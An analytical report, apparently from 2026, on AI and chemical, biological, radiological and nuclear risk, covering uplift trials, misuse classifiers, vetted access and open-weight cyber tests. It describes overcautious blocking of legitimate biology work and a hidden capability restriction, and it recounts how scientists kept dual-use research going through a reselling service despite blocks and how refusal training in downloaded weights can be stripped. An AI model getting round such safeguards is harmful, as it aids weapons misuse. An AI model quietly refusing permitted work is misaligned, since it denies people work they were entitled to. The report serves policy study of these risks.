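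*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, reaches a compatible conclusion about who gains. Agents are getting better at long plans and at directing robots, but they are still poor at interpreting ambiguous physical results and at open-ended troubleshooting. The paper therefore treats well-funded groups that can pair agents with automated equipment as a greater concern than a lone novice with a chatbot. Those groups could also use agents to coordinate tasks and track results, which might make up for some of the poor organisation that hampered earlier programmes, though probably not for leaders who punish people for reporting bad news.

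Several barriers would remain despite all this. Attackers still have to obtain materials and a place to work, avoid infecting themselves, and turn a biological agent into a weapon without being noticed. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders and customers. Fear of discovery alone can also disrupt a programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, the prospect of an inspection or police raid could lead a programme to halt work, move equipment or destroy part of its stock. These barriers matter more if safeguards in the software are weak. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that safeguards built into individual biological tools will be enough, because AI agents may ignore or disable them.

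### Known threats and new ones

The Frontier Model Forum separates two dangers that public debate often treats as one. AI could lower the barriers to entry, letting more people do what specialists already can. It could also raise the ceiling of harm, letting specialists make something nobody could make before. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons differ in roughly the same way.

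Whether more novices could recreate a known threat depends mainly on skill and persistence. The most useful evidence would come from a trial that used current models, ran longer than Active Site's, and required participants to combine separate harmless tasks into one process. Sceptics would find it hard to explain away a large gain for the AI group, but a null result would be less informative because volunteers may be less determined than an attacker.

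Records of real plots would also help. If most plotters gave up or were caught before they reached a laboratory, better laboratory advice would change little, but if most failed in the laboratory, it could change a lot. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says there have been fewer than two dozen biological attacks in history, which she thinks is too few to tell whether knowledge was the barrier. Even this small record is at risk, because the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland database of non-state CBRN activity in 2024, according to Arnold and Mauroni (2026) in *Possible Is Not Plausible*. They accept that worries about AI may be valid, but complain that hypothetical attacks are drawing attention away from existing threats from states, and suggest that companies help pay for the data.

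Trials with novices provide almost no evidence about whether specialists could make something new. To find out, researchers would need to give specialists a harmless design problem, with and without AI, and test the results in a laboratory. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and validated. The nearest public result is the set of 16 viable bacteriophages, and later work found that viable designs from one such model stayed close to known viruses. A new genetic sequence is not necessarily dangerous, since a virus needs several other properties to cause an epidemic. Evidence that AI could reliably predict or improve those properties would be more worrying than evidence that it could design even more novel sequences.

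Neither question quite covers a trained person who wants to use a known agent. The 2001 anthrax letters were such a case, if the FBI was right about who sent them. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than novices. Few trained people want to attack, but those who do may have legitimate access to a laboratory, which removes some of the barriers that would stop a novice. A trial could measure how much AI helps trained people by giving working biologists an unfamiliar but harmless procedure from a neighbouring field.

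## Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is much less public evidence about AI and chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons than about AI and biology or hacking. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) lists ten earlier studies of CBRN uplift with human participants. Nine dealt wholly or mainly with biology. The other, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, covered a mix of CBRN subjects and found no significant uplift. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, published in the newsletter osint4cbrne, argues that safety tests measure biological risk in detail but mostly ignore chemical weapons.

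Secrecy is the main obstacle to public testing of AI models on nuclear weapons. Governments classify much of what a good test would ask about, so a private company may not know whether a model's answer is correct or dangerous. In October 2024 President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Such tests can inform a government, but outside researchers cannot check the results or build on them.

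Physical trials in biology can use harmless substitutes, but using a substitute for fissile material or a controlled chemical would remove the difficulty of obtaining the real material, which may be the hardest part of a plot. For chemical and nuclear weapons, researchers can therefore do little more than score written plans.

### The barriers for each weapon

Chemical weapons probably have the lowest barriers of the three. Many people have studied chemistry, and industry uses toxic chemicals lawfully, although an international treaty restricts the most dangerous ones. Facilities matter more as the quantity grows. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of plots by non-state groups, in which 214 of 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent (55 per cent) ended in use. Only 11 of the 387 caused 100 or more casualties, so carrying out an attack has been far easier than causing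 mass harm. Detection depends partly on inspections and on monitoring purchases, and governments can let it weaken. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

Radiological weapons need neither a production plant nor a nuclear designer's expertise, so the main barrier is access to a strong radioactive source. Governments license and guard these sources, and radiation detectors can help the authorities find any that go missing. The same database lists 42 radiological plots, of which three ended in use and none caused 100 or more casualties.

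All four barriers are high for nuclear weapons. Producing fissile material requires facilities on the scale of a state programme, and designing a weapon requires specialists. Authorities also search hard for missing material, and they recovered it in 19 of 23 known cases of theft or unauthorised transfer of the most dangerous nuclear materials, though the number of undetected thefts is unknown.

AI advice mainly supplies expertise, so it could increase risk most where barriers other than expertise are low. This is a good reason for developers to test models on chemical weapons more often than they have so far.

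### A trial across all four domains

Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran the largest published human trial of CBRN planning. They report 527 participants, although their group sizes add up to 531. Participants wrote attack plans with or without a then-unreleased frontier model. Experts scored the plans, but nobody carried out any part of them.

For the chemical, biological and radiological parts, the team defined a non-expert as someone who had completed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in it. The nuclear part had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. The team excluded people with no training because it thought they could not act on a model's advice, and trained people because they could already plan an attack without it. Excluding trained people is harder to defend, since many biosecurity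 experts worry most about them. It also leaves out science graduates, the group described in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

Participants worked in three groups. One planned for a day with an ordinary search engine, and another planned for a day with the model. The third planned for a day without the model, then spent a second day revising the same plans with it. This let the team measure separately how much AI helps someone write a new plan and how much it helps someone improve an existing one.

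Two technical experts and two specialists in security or terrorism scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI. More experts joined when the scores differed widely. The scorers rated each stage's accuracy, completeness and chance of success, assuming all earlier stages had worked. They also estimated the whole plan's chance of delivering a weapon and of causing mass casualties.

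Uplift counted as "material" if the model improved any of these scores by at least a tenth of the scale, such as one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on a probability estimate. The gain also had to appear in both new and revised plans, and to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard stricter as the number of comparisons grows. With 25 comparisons, for example, each would have to meet a 0.2 per cent level.

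The team also set criteria for the model's instructions and the plans' reliability. Experts had to rate at least 10 per cent of sampled conversations as equal to teaching by someone with a doctorate, and more than 70 per cent of AI-assisted plans had to draw on technical instruction from the model. To assess reliability, the team compared the experts' estimates for AI-assisted plans with how often real plots had succeeded.

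| Domain | Material uplift | Conversations at expert level | Estimated chance of delivery with AI | Reliability threshold for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Only the radiological domain met every criterion, and the gain there was mainly in the technical quality of new plans. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but not by enough to meet the criteria, and it brought no technical gain. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. The nuclear part covered obtaining and moving material, and "delivery" in the table means delivery of that material. The trial therefore provides no evidence about whether AI helps people design a nuclear weapon.

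The chemical result shows why the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of uplift. Experts rated more than two-thirds of the chemical conversations as expert-level, yet the plans written with the model were technically no better than those written with a search engine. Either the search engine gave much the same information, or participants could not use the better explanations.

### How firm the results are

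The radiological finding is less secure than it appears in the table. The team's rule requires a gain in both new and revised plans, but in discussing the results, the team reports a significant technical gain only in new ones. Technical experts gave radiological plans written with AI from the start an average 28 per cent chance of delivery, compared with 17 per cent for plans that people began without AI and then revised with it. Those revising plans may have kept weak ideas from their first drafts. The group that used AI from the start was also the smallest in the trial, with 35 people.

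Nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the extra four hours or a fresh look at the plan. Revising with AI also did not always help. In at least one domain, new and revised plans showed significant changes in opposite directions, so on some measure, using the model was associated with worse plans.

The lack of a finding in the other domains is also only weak evidence that AI gave no help. In the chemical domain, 45 people used AI from the start and 92 planned without it. If the correction covered 25 comparisons, a gain would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for a trial of that size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That would be about 1.8 points on the 11-point scale if the standard deviation were 2.5 points. Under the trial's rule, a gain of one point is material, so the trial could easily have missed a material gain.

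The reliability thresholds are even harder to interpret because they differ so much. Chemical plans failed with an 11 per cent chance of delivery, but the same figure would have passed in the radiological domain, where the threshold was 7 per cent. That threshold is based on three past cases. The threshold for radiological mass casualties, 2 per cent, is based on a single incident with 50 casualties, because no plot had reached 100. The team also used whichever panel's average was lower. In biology, this meant using the technical experts' 7 per cent estimate for the chance of delivery instead of the security specialists' 25 per cent, which was also just under the threshold.

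The trial nevertheless led the model's developers to train it against the kinds of radiological help they had found and to update their content moderation. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

### Chemical design tools and the treaty body

Specialised chemistry software raises a different concern from chatbots because it can propose substances that are not in any textbook. In 2022, researchers showed that they could redirect a commercial drug-discovery model to propose toxic compounds. These were predictions, and a person would still have had to make the substances and test whether the predictions were right.

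Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, had already recommended in 2018 that it keep assessing AI. They held a workshop on AI in chemistry, including drug discovery, three months after the demonstration appeared. In a September 2025 note, the OPCW listed new toxic substances among its concerns about misuse, along with cyber attacks on chemical plants and the malicious use of automated weapons (OPCW, 2025).

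A group of 15 specialists spent that year studying the subject for the organisation. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the drug-discovery demonstration as a sign that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemistry. It suggests that companies selling AI tools that plan chemical synthesis could check who their users are, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test for dangerous abilities before release. It also recommends that the OPCW keep a list of these companies, with special attention to tools anyone can use without verification, and compile warning signs of misuse for national authorities.

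The specialists were also concerned about detection. Someone who could design a molecule with AI and order the work from a remote automated laboratory might never buy or handle the ingredients, so monitoring purchases would give the authorities only partial information. Records of who uses these laboratories and what they request would become more important.

About half of the report's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process countries' declarations, train inspectors and identify chemicals. One is to use AI to look for possible new ways to make known chemical weapons, so that the organisation can prepare for them. This would give the OPCW itself a dual-use capability. The recommendations are not binding. OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation of the findings, describes the work as purely scientific and leaves political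 decisions to the organisation's head and its member states.

### Detecting nuclear questions

A US government agency has helped an AI developer look for nuclear misuse without publishing nuclear secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written in a form that company staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The company had begun running the classifier on a limited share of Claude traffic by 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

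Because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented prompts, and the NNSA checked the labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

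These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 9 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80. Small error rates matter because real misuse is rare. Suppose there are 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 worrying ones. If the classifier flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will produce 1,000 false alarms and about 9 or 10 correct ones.

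The classifier did raise false alarms in real use, flagging people who were only discussing the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers used deliberately worrying prompts, which a careful proliferator might avoid.

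The partnership's future is unclear. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a "supply chain risk", although a California judge had found the Pentagon's use of a different rule illegal (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Neither ruling decided what the Energy Department should do. Developers cannot easily replace a partner with access to nuclear secrets, so this kind of safeguard depends on good relations with the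 government.

### Whether one CBRN threshold is sound

A single threshold across weapon types can work if developers define it by harm, as Google DeepMind does, because a thousand deaths are equally serious whichever weapon causes them. But it is a poor way to combine test results. Gupta and colleagues summarise their trial as "below threshold overall", with the radiological domain slightly above. A reader who saw only the first half of that summary would miss the one domain where action was needed.

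The opposite rule would restrict all four domains when any one of them triggers it, so a developer might block legitimate questions about chemistry and biology because of a radiological result.

The barriers also differ too much for one test of knowledge to cover all four domains, so developers should test and rate each domain separately, even if one team handles them all. They should also state the evidence for each rating, because the meaning of "low risk" depends on whether anyone has run a classified test of weapon design.

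## How developers limit dangerous help

Developers that think a model is capable enough to need safeguards usually combine several, so that a dangerous request that gets past one may still be stopped by another. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous request in ten, and they fail independently, together they miss one in a hundred. But a request disguised well enough to get past one will often get past the other, so the real figure is probably worse. Developers therefore gain most from combining safeguards that check different things.

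### The layers

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It stops people who ask directly and costs almost nothing to run. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* calls it the main way that developers reduce biological risk. However, the model has to judge most requests from the conversation alone, so it has little evidence to use when someone hides the purpose of their work. In February 2026, Anthropic still relied mainly on this training to protect some of its weaker models, and kept further safeguards for stronger ones.

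A classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. Because it is separate, a user who talks the main model into helping still has to get past the classifier. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples produced from written rules about what to allow and what to restrict. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 is triggered, the system still answers the user by passing the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

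Developers monitor accounts to find misuse that a classifier misses, reviewing many conversations together, usually after they have happened. A question that seems ordinary by itself may look suspicious as part of a long project. Monitoring lets developers investigate and close accounts, but it requires them to keep records of what people wrote.

Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that the developer withholds from the public. When Anthropic introduced its stronger protections in 2025, it manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers, checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept their information secure. The security check matters because anyone who takes over a vetted laboratory's account gains the same access as the laboratory.

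Developers also share information about threats. A person banned by one company can go to another, so bans work better when companies warn each other. Anthropic hires outside firms to look for leaked passwords and for signs that people have found ways past its defences, and it pays researchers who report serious weaknesses.

Finally, developers protect the model's weights from theft. Someone with a copy could run the model on their own computers, without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or vetting, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

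Safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which summarises a review by independent experts. Some of Anthropic's safeguards were also not running for nearly a year.

### What a classifier costs

Because misuse is rare, a classifier that blocks requests has the same problem with false alarms as Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and each false alarm can stop someone's work. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest, so it makes 95 correct blocks and about 1,000 false ones, and lets five dangerous requests through. If every request came from a different person and the developer closed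 the account behind every block, about ten innocent people would lose their accounts for each person who had made a dangerous request.

A stricter setting catches more dangerous requests but can also block many more harmless ones. If the same classifier caught 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the others, it would stop four more dangerous requests and about 9,000 more harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified if one of the four dangerous ones could contribute to an epidemic, but it would be far out of proportion for stopping petty fraud.

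The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Suppose working biologists send 10,000 of the million requests and receive all 1,000 false blocks in the first example. The classifier would then wrongly block one in ten of their requests and none from other users.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but thought that finishing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless sessions that stopped partway through a task.

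In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85 per cent fewer biology blocks in its tests. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork, and doctors asking clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement gave no figure for how many it missed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction in blocks came from more accurate classification and how much from looser standards.

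The blocks can seem arbitrary to researchers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im by a researcher in the field, describes Claude Opus refusing test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. In September the researcher and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked six models about a method of preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick gave two of the open-weight models higher marks than Opus 5. One question marked by one judge is too small a test to rank the models, but it shows that a safeguard can block useful work without keeping the information from anyone.

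LatchBio quotes a similar complaint from Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who said of using frontier AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration". LatchBio has built a test that scores agents on recognising biological risks as well as on refusing, because a test that counted only refusals would rate a model that refuses everything as perfectly safe. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for people doing beneficial research.

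Too many false blocks can also weaken safety by driving legitimate users to services with fewer protections. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models said his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

Developers face the same choice in cyber security. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it warned that a new cyber classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. The next version, Fable 5.1, interrupted coding sessions about 60 per cent less often, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, partly because Anthropic now let the public use the model to find software flaws, though not to build attacks that exploit them. That distinction is imperfect, but a classifier can use it. In much of biology, work towards a treatment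 and work towards a weapon look the same for longer than in cyber security.

### Five cases in biology

The best public evidence on this problem comes from five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its services for biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists who used Claude for dual-use research in places where Anthropic does not offer its service. Several had links to state programmes or, in one case, a military institute. Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm, and it did not name them or their institutions.

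The help they received varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about planning experiments, analysing data and writing up the results. Classifiers had kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used only weak ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a more capable model would have given.

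In another case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistics and what to do if the experiments failed. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim of the research was on the safer side of dual-use work. Opus 5 is also the model that answers when Fable 5's classifier blocks a biology question. Falling back to a weaker model therefore reduces the help a trained scientist can get, but the weaker model can still design research.

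In a third case, the classifiers worked as Anthropic intended and blocked every request for help with a worrying grant proposal. An investigation then found that the requests had come through a service whose users included dozens of life scientists. Anthropic closed the accounts and told the authorities and other affected AI companies, but the service's operator was back within days. The research continued despite the blocks, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

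The last two cases involved designing compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The classifier did not block most of this work, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, not to stop specialists from inventing something new. One of these researchers asked Claude to keep some descriptions in progress reports vague. That might have been concealment, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to be guarded about unpublished work.

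Asking the researchers directly might not settle such doubts, because a scientist can describe a project honestly without knowing how others plan to use it. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive research.

The cases suggest that scientists in sensitive programmes want to use Claude and similar models, and will break Anthropic's rules to do so. They do not show that Claude helped anyone make a weapon, and Anthropic itself says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. Anthropic chose the cases, and outsiders cannot examine the conversations. A wider search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases also do not measure uplift, because an expert who gets a grant application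 in an hour has saved time but may have been able to write it alone.

Anthropic concluded that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. A classifier treats the same words the same way whoever writes them, so it must either allow a piece of dual-use research for everyone or block it even for people trying to cure a disease. Anthropic says a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" where the user's intent is impossible to read. The developer then needs information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is, where they work and what their account has done before. Anthropic still wants classifiers to guard the most dangerous content.

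The argument is sound but incomplete, because the five cases also show how hard the vetting will be. These were trained people, some with credible institutions and plausible projects, and they might have passed a check of scientific credentials. They differed from other researchers mostly in their location and sponsors. To exclude such people, a programme has to judge governments and institutions as well as scientists, and it will turn away some honest researchers because of where they work.

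### Access for vetted users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public in September 2026 and offers the same model to vetted users, with looser restrictions, as Claude Mythos 5.1. Security specialists apply through one programme and life scientists through another, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The life scientists' version loosens the restrictions on professional research but keeps the other safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model offered on the same terms.

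OpenAI has a similar arrangement. GPT-Rosalind is its model specialised for the life sciences, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access, each with its own models and biological safeguards. OpenAI reviews an organisation's application and decides which level it qualifies for. Organisations that want fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general models apply separately and must give details of themselves and their planned uses, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

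Vetting can also give defenders a head start. Early access to Claude Mythos Preview was meant to do this for software companies. In May 2026, OpenAI extended access to GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers and US government partners working on public health and pandemic preparedness, as announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. A head start may matter more in biology than in software, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a patch.

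### Objections to vetting

Organisations with the most resources pass vetting most easily. GPT-Rosalind's early customers included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Companies of that size have lawyers and security staff who can complete an application. A hospital laboratory in a poor country may need the model more urgently but have no staff to apply for it.

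Researchers with access could gain a large advantage. Anthropic reports that, in laboratory tests across 12 targets, nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their intended target. The typical rate in protein design is 10 to 15 per cent. Finding a molecule that attaches well is an early step in developing many drugs, so laboratories without access could fall behind even if their science is just as good.

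Developers have begun to widen access, but slowly and starting in the United States. OpenAI has a plan for laboratories at American universities, but it does not let them connect the model to their own software through OpenAI's programming interface. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add others in the US and abroad. The government's involvement may make the vetting more thorough, but it also means that a foreign scientist's access can depend on their country's relations with the United States.

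Privacy is a harder problem, because monitoring works best when the developer can read what users write. Scientists may give a model unpublished results, patients' data or ideas that rivals would want. Anthropic's misuse report says that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" with defensive value, and argues that this early insight could help governments respond to threats. It could, but it also gives innocent researchers good reason to hesitate before using the service. The report also treats keeping some record of conversations as necessary for safe access to advanced biology.

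As a compromise for businesses, Anthropic proposes storing the records in computing systems that the customer controls. Automated checks would still look for misuse, and the customer would normally carry out any human review. This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password. It offers much less protection if the organisation itself is behind the misuse, because it would be reviewing its own conversations. Vetting an institution properly at the start therefore matters more when the developer gives it more privacy.

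Some scientists object to the restrictions. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports that many researchers see specialised biological AI tools as a net benefit to defence, since they can speed up work on diagnostic tests, antitoxins and treatments. It adds that the largest barrier is turning a digital design into a protein that works in the real world. If so, restricting design tools may burden thousands of defenders to block something few attackers could use. This is a strong argument against broad blocks on students and novices, but a weaker one against restricting trained people with laboratories, such as the scientists in Anthropic's cases, who are most able to get past that barrier.

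Scientific freedom includes being able to pursue a question before knowing whether it will be useful. An application form that asks for intended uses suits a company developing a particular drug better than a researcher exploring without a set goal. People may also avoid subjects that could trigger a block or an investigation, and a count of false positives would not include the questions they avoided asking.

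University safety committees and funders already act as gatekeepers for research, and funders reject most proposals. The objection to AI companies as gatekeepers is that they answer to their owners, set their own criteria and may compete with the people they turn away. OpenAI's *Request access* says the company looks for beneficial use and legitimate scientific research, but those terms leave reviewers a great deal of discretion.

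This power can go wrong, as it did in June 2026. Fable 5 had safeguards that limited its help with developing frontier language models, and users could not see when they applied. Anthropic defended the restriction but later apologised and made the safeguards visible, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic develops such models itself, so users had reason to suspect a commercial motive, whether or not there was one. An open refusal is much better than a quietly weakened answer, because a biologist could waste months relying on the weakened answer.

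Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. They report growing calls for the US government to do this itself, in place of voluntary consultations with developers. The case for outside oversight also applies to reviewing the people who want to use the models. Developers could address part of this concern now by publishing their criteria, giving reasons when they reject an applicant and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. A public body could go further and set one standard for all developers, so that a laboratory would not have to prove its good faith to each company separately.

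## Models that anyone can download

Classifiers, account monitoring and vetting work only when users send their requests to the developer's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't apply these safeguards to anyone who runs the model elsewhere. If someone finds a weakness in a closed model's safeguards, the company can fix it for every user at once or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

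A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. Some recent models rarely refuse even without such changes. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

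Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Many users will therefore use it through a hosting company, which could monitor its customers. But different hosts can set different rules, and a criminal group with enough money can rent or buy the hardware to run the model.

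Releasing weights also leaves less time for outside testing. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the British and American governments had 11 days to test it before the release became irreversible. Their results came out on 23 July. AISI published its assessment of the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 8 December, more than a month after the weights came out. Testing after the weights are out can still warn defenders, but it can't affect the decision to release them.

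Even a timely test measures only the model as it is at the time. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training. Anyone else with enough money could also train the published K3 weights further, so the July results don't show how capable a model built from those weights could become.

### The tests of Kimi K3

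AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the July tests together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. The best closed models finished six or seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3 finished one, which raised its average. Its other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps.

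One success in ten is a rough measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts on networks like this one would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on browser software, scoring 32.2 per cent compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

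The evaluators had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities fairly but don't show how much help an attacker can get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work. An attacker might get more help from a model that reaches step 17 than from a more capable one whose safeguards block the first request.

The assessment's estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models, because it rests on ExploitBench alone while the others draw on more tasks and more kinds of skill. The evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. This limit does not affect the simulated network result, which comes from a separate test.

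By December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos 5, released in June, in AISI's tests on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. On one range, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 completed two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a harder version of that range, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These differences are too small to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. Neither model completed Zero Energy, and none of the networks had live defenders.

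Faisal (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI again switched off the closed model's safeguards and tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. Kimi did not refuse any requests, and each successful attack cost about $42.

### How much time restrictions buy

When a developer restricts a dangerous closed model, attackers who can't get access have to wait for an open-weight model that is just as good. Several groups have estimated the wait. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, which also tracks general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the release of each open-weight model and the release of the first public closed model with at least the same general score.

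| Ability | Open-weight models | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days | Raschka |

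Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability, and further in whole attacks than in single skills. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on AISI's short puzzles, but on the simulated network it only matched one nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than puzzles. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old closed model that wasn't at the frontier, so the estimate of four to seven months fits the best open-weight model better than the others.

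A lower price could partly make up for a model's lower ability. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. But extra attempts are little use if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

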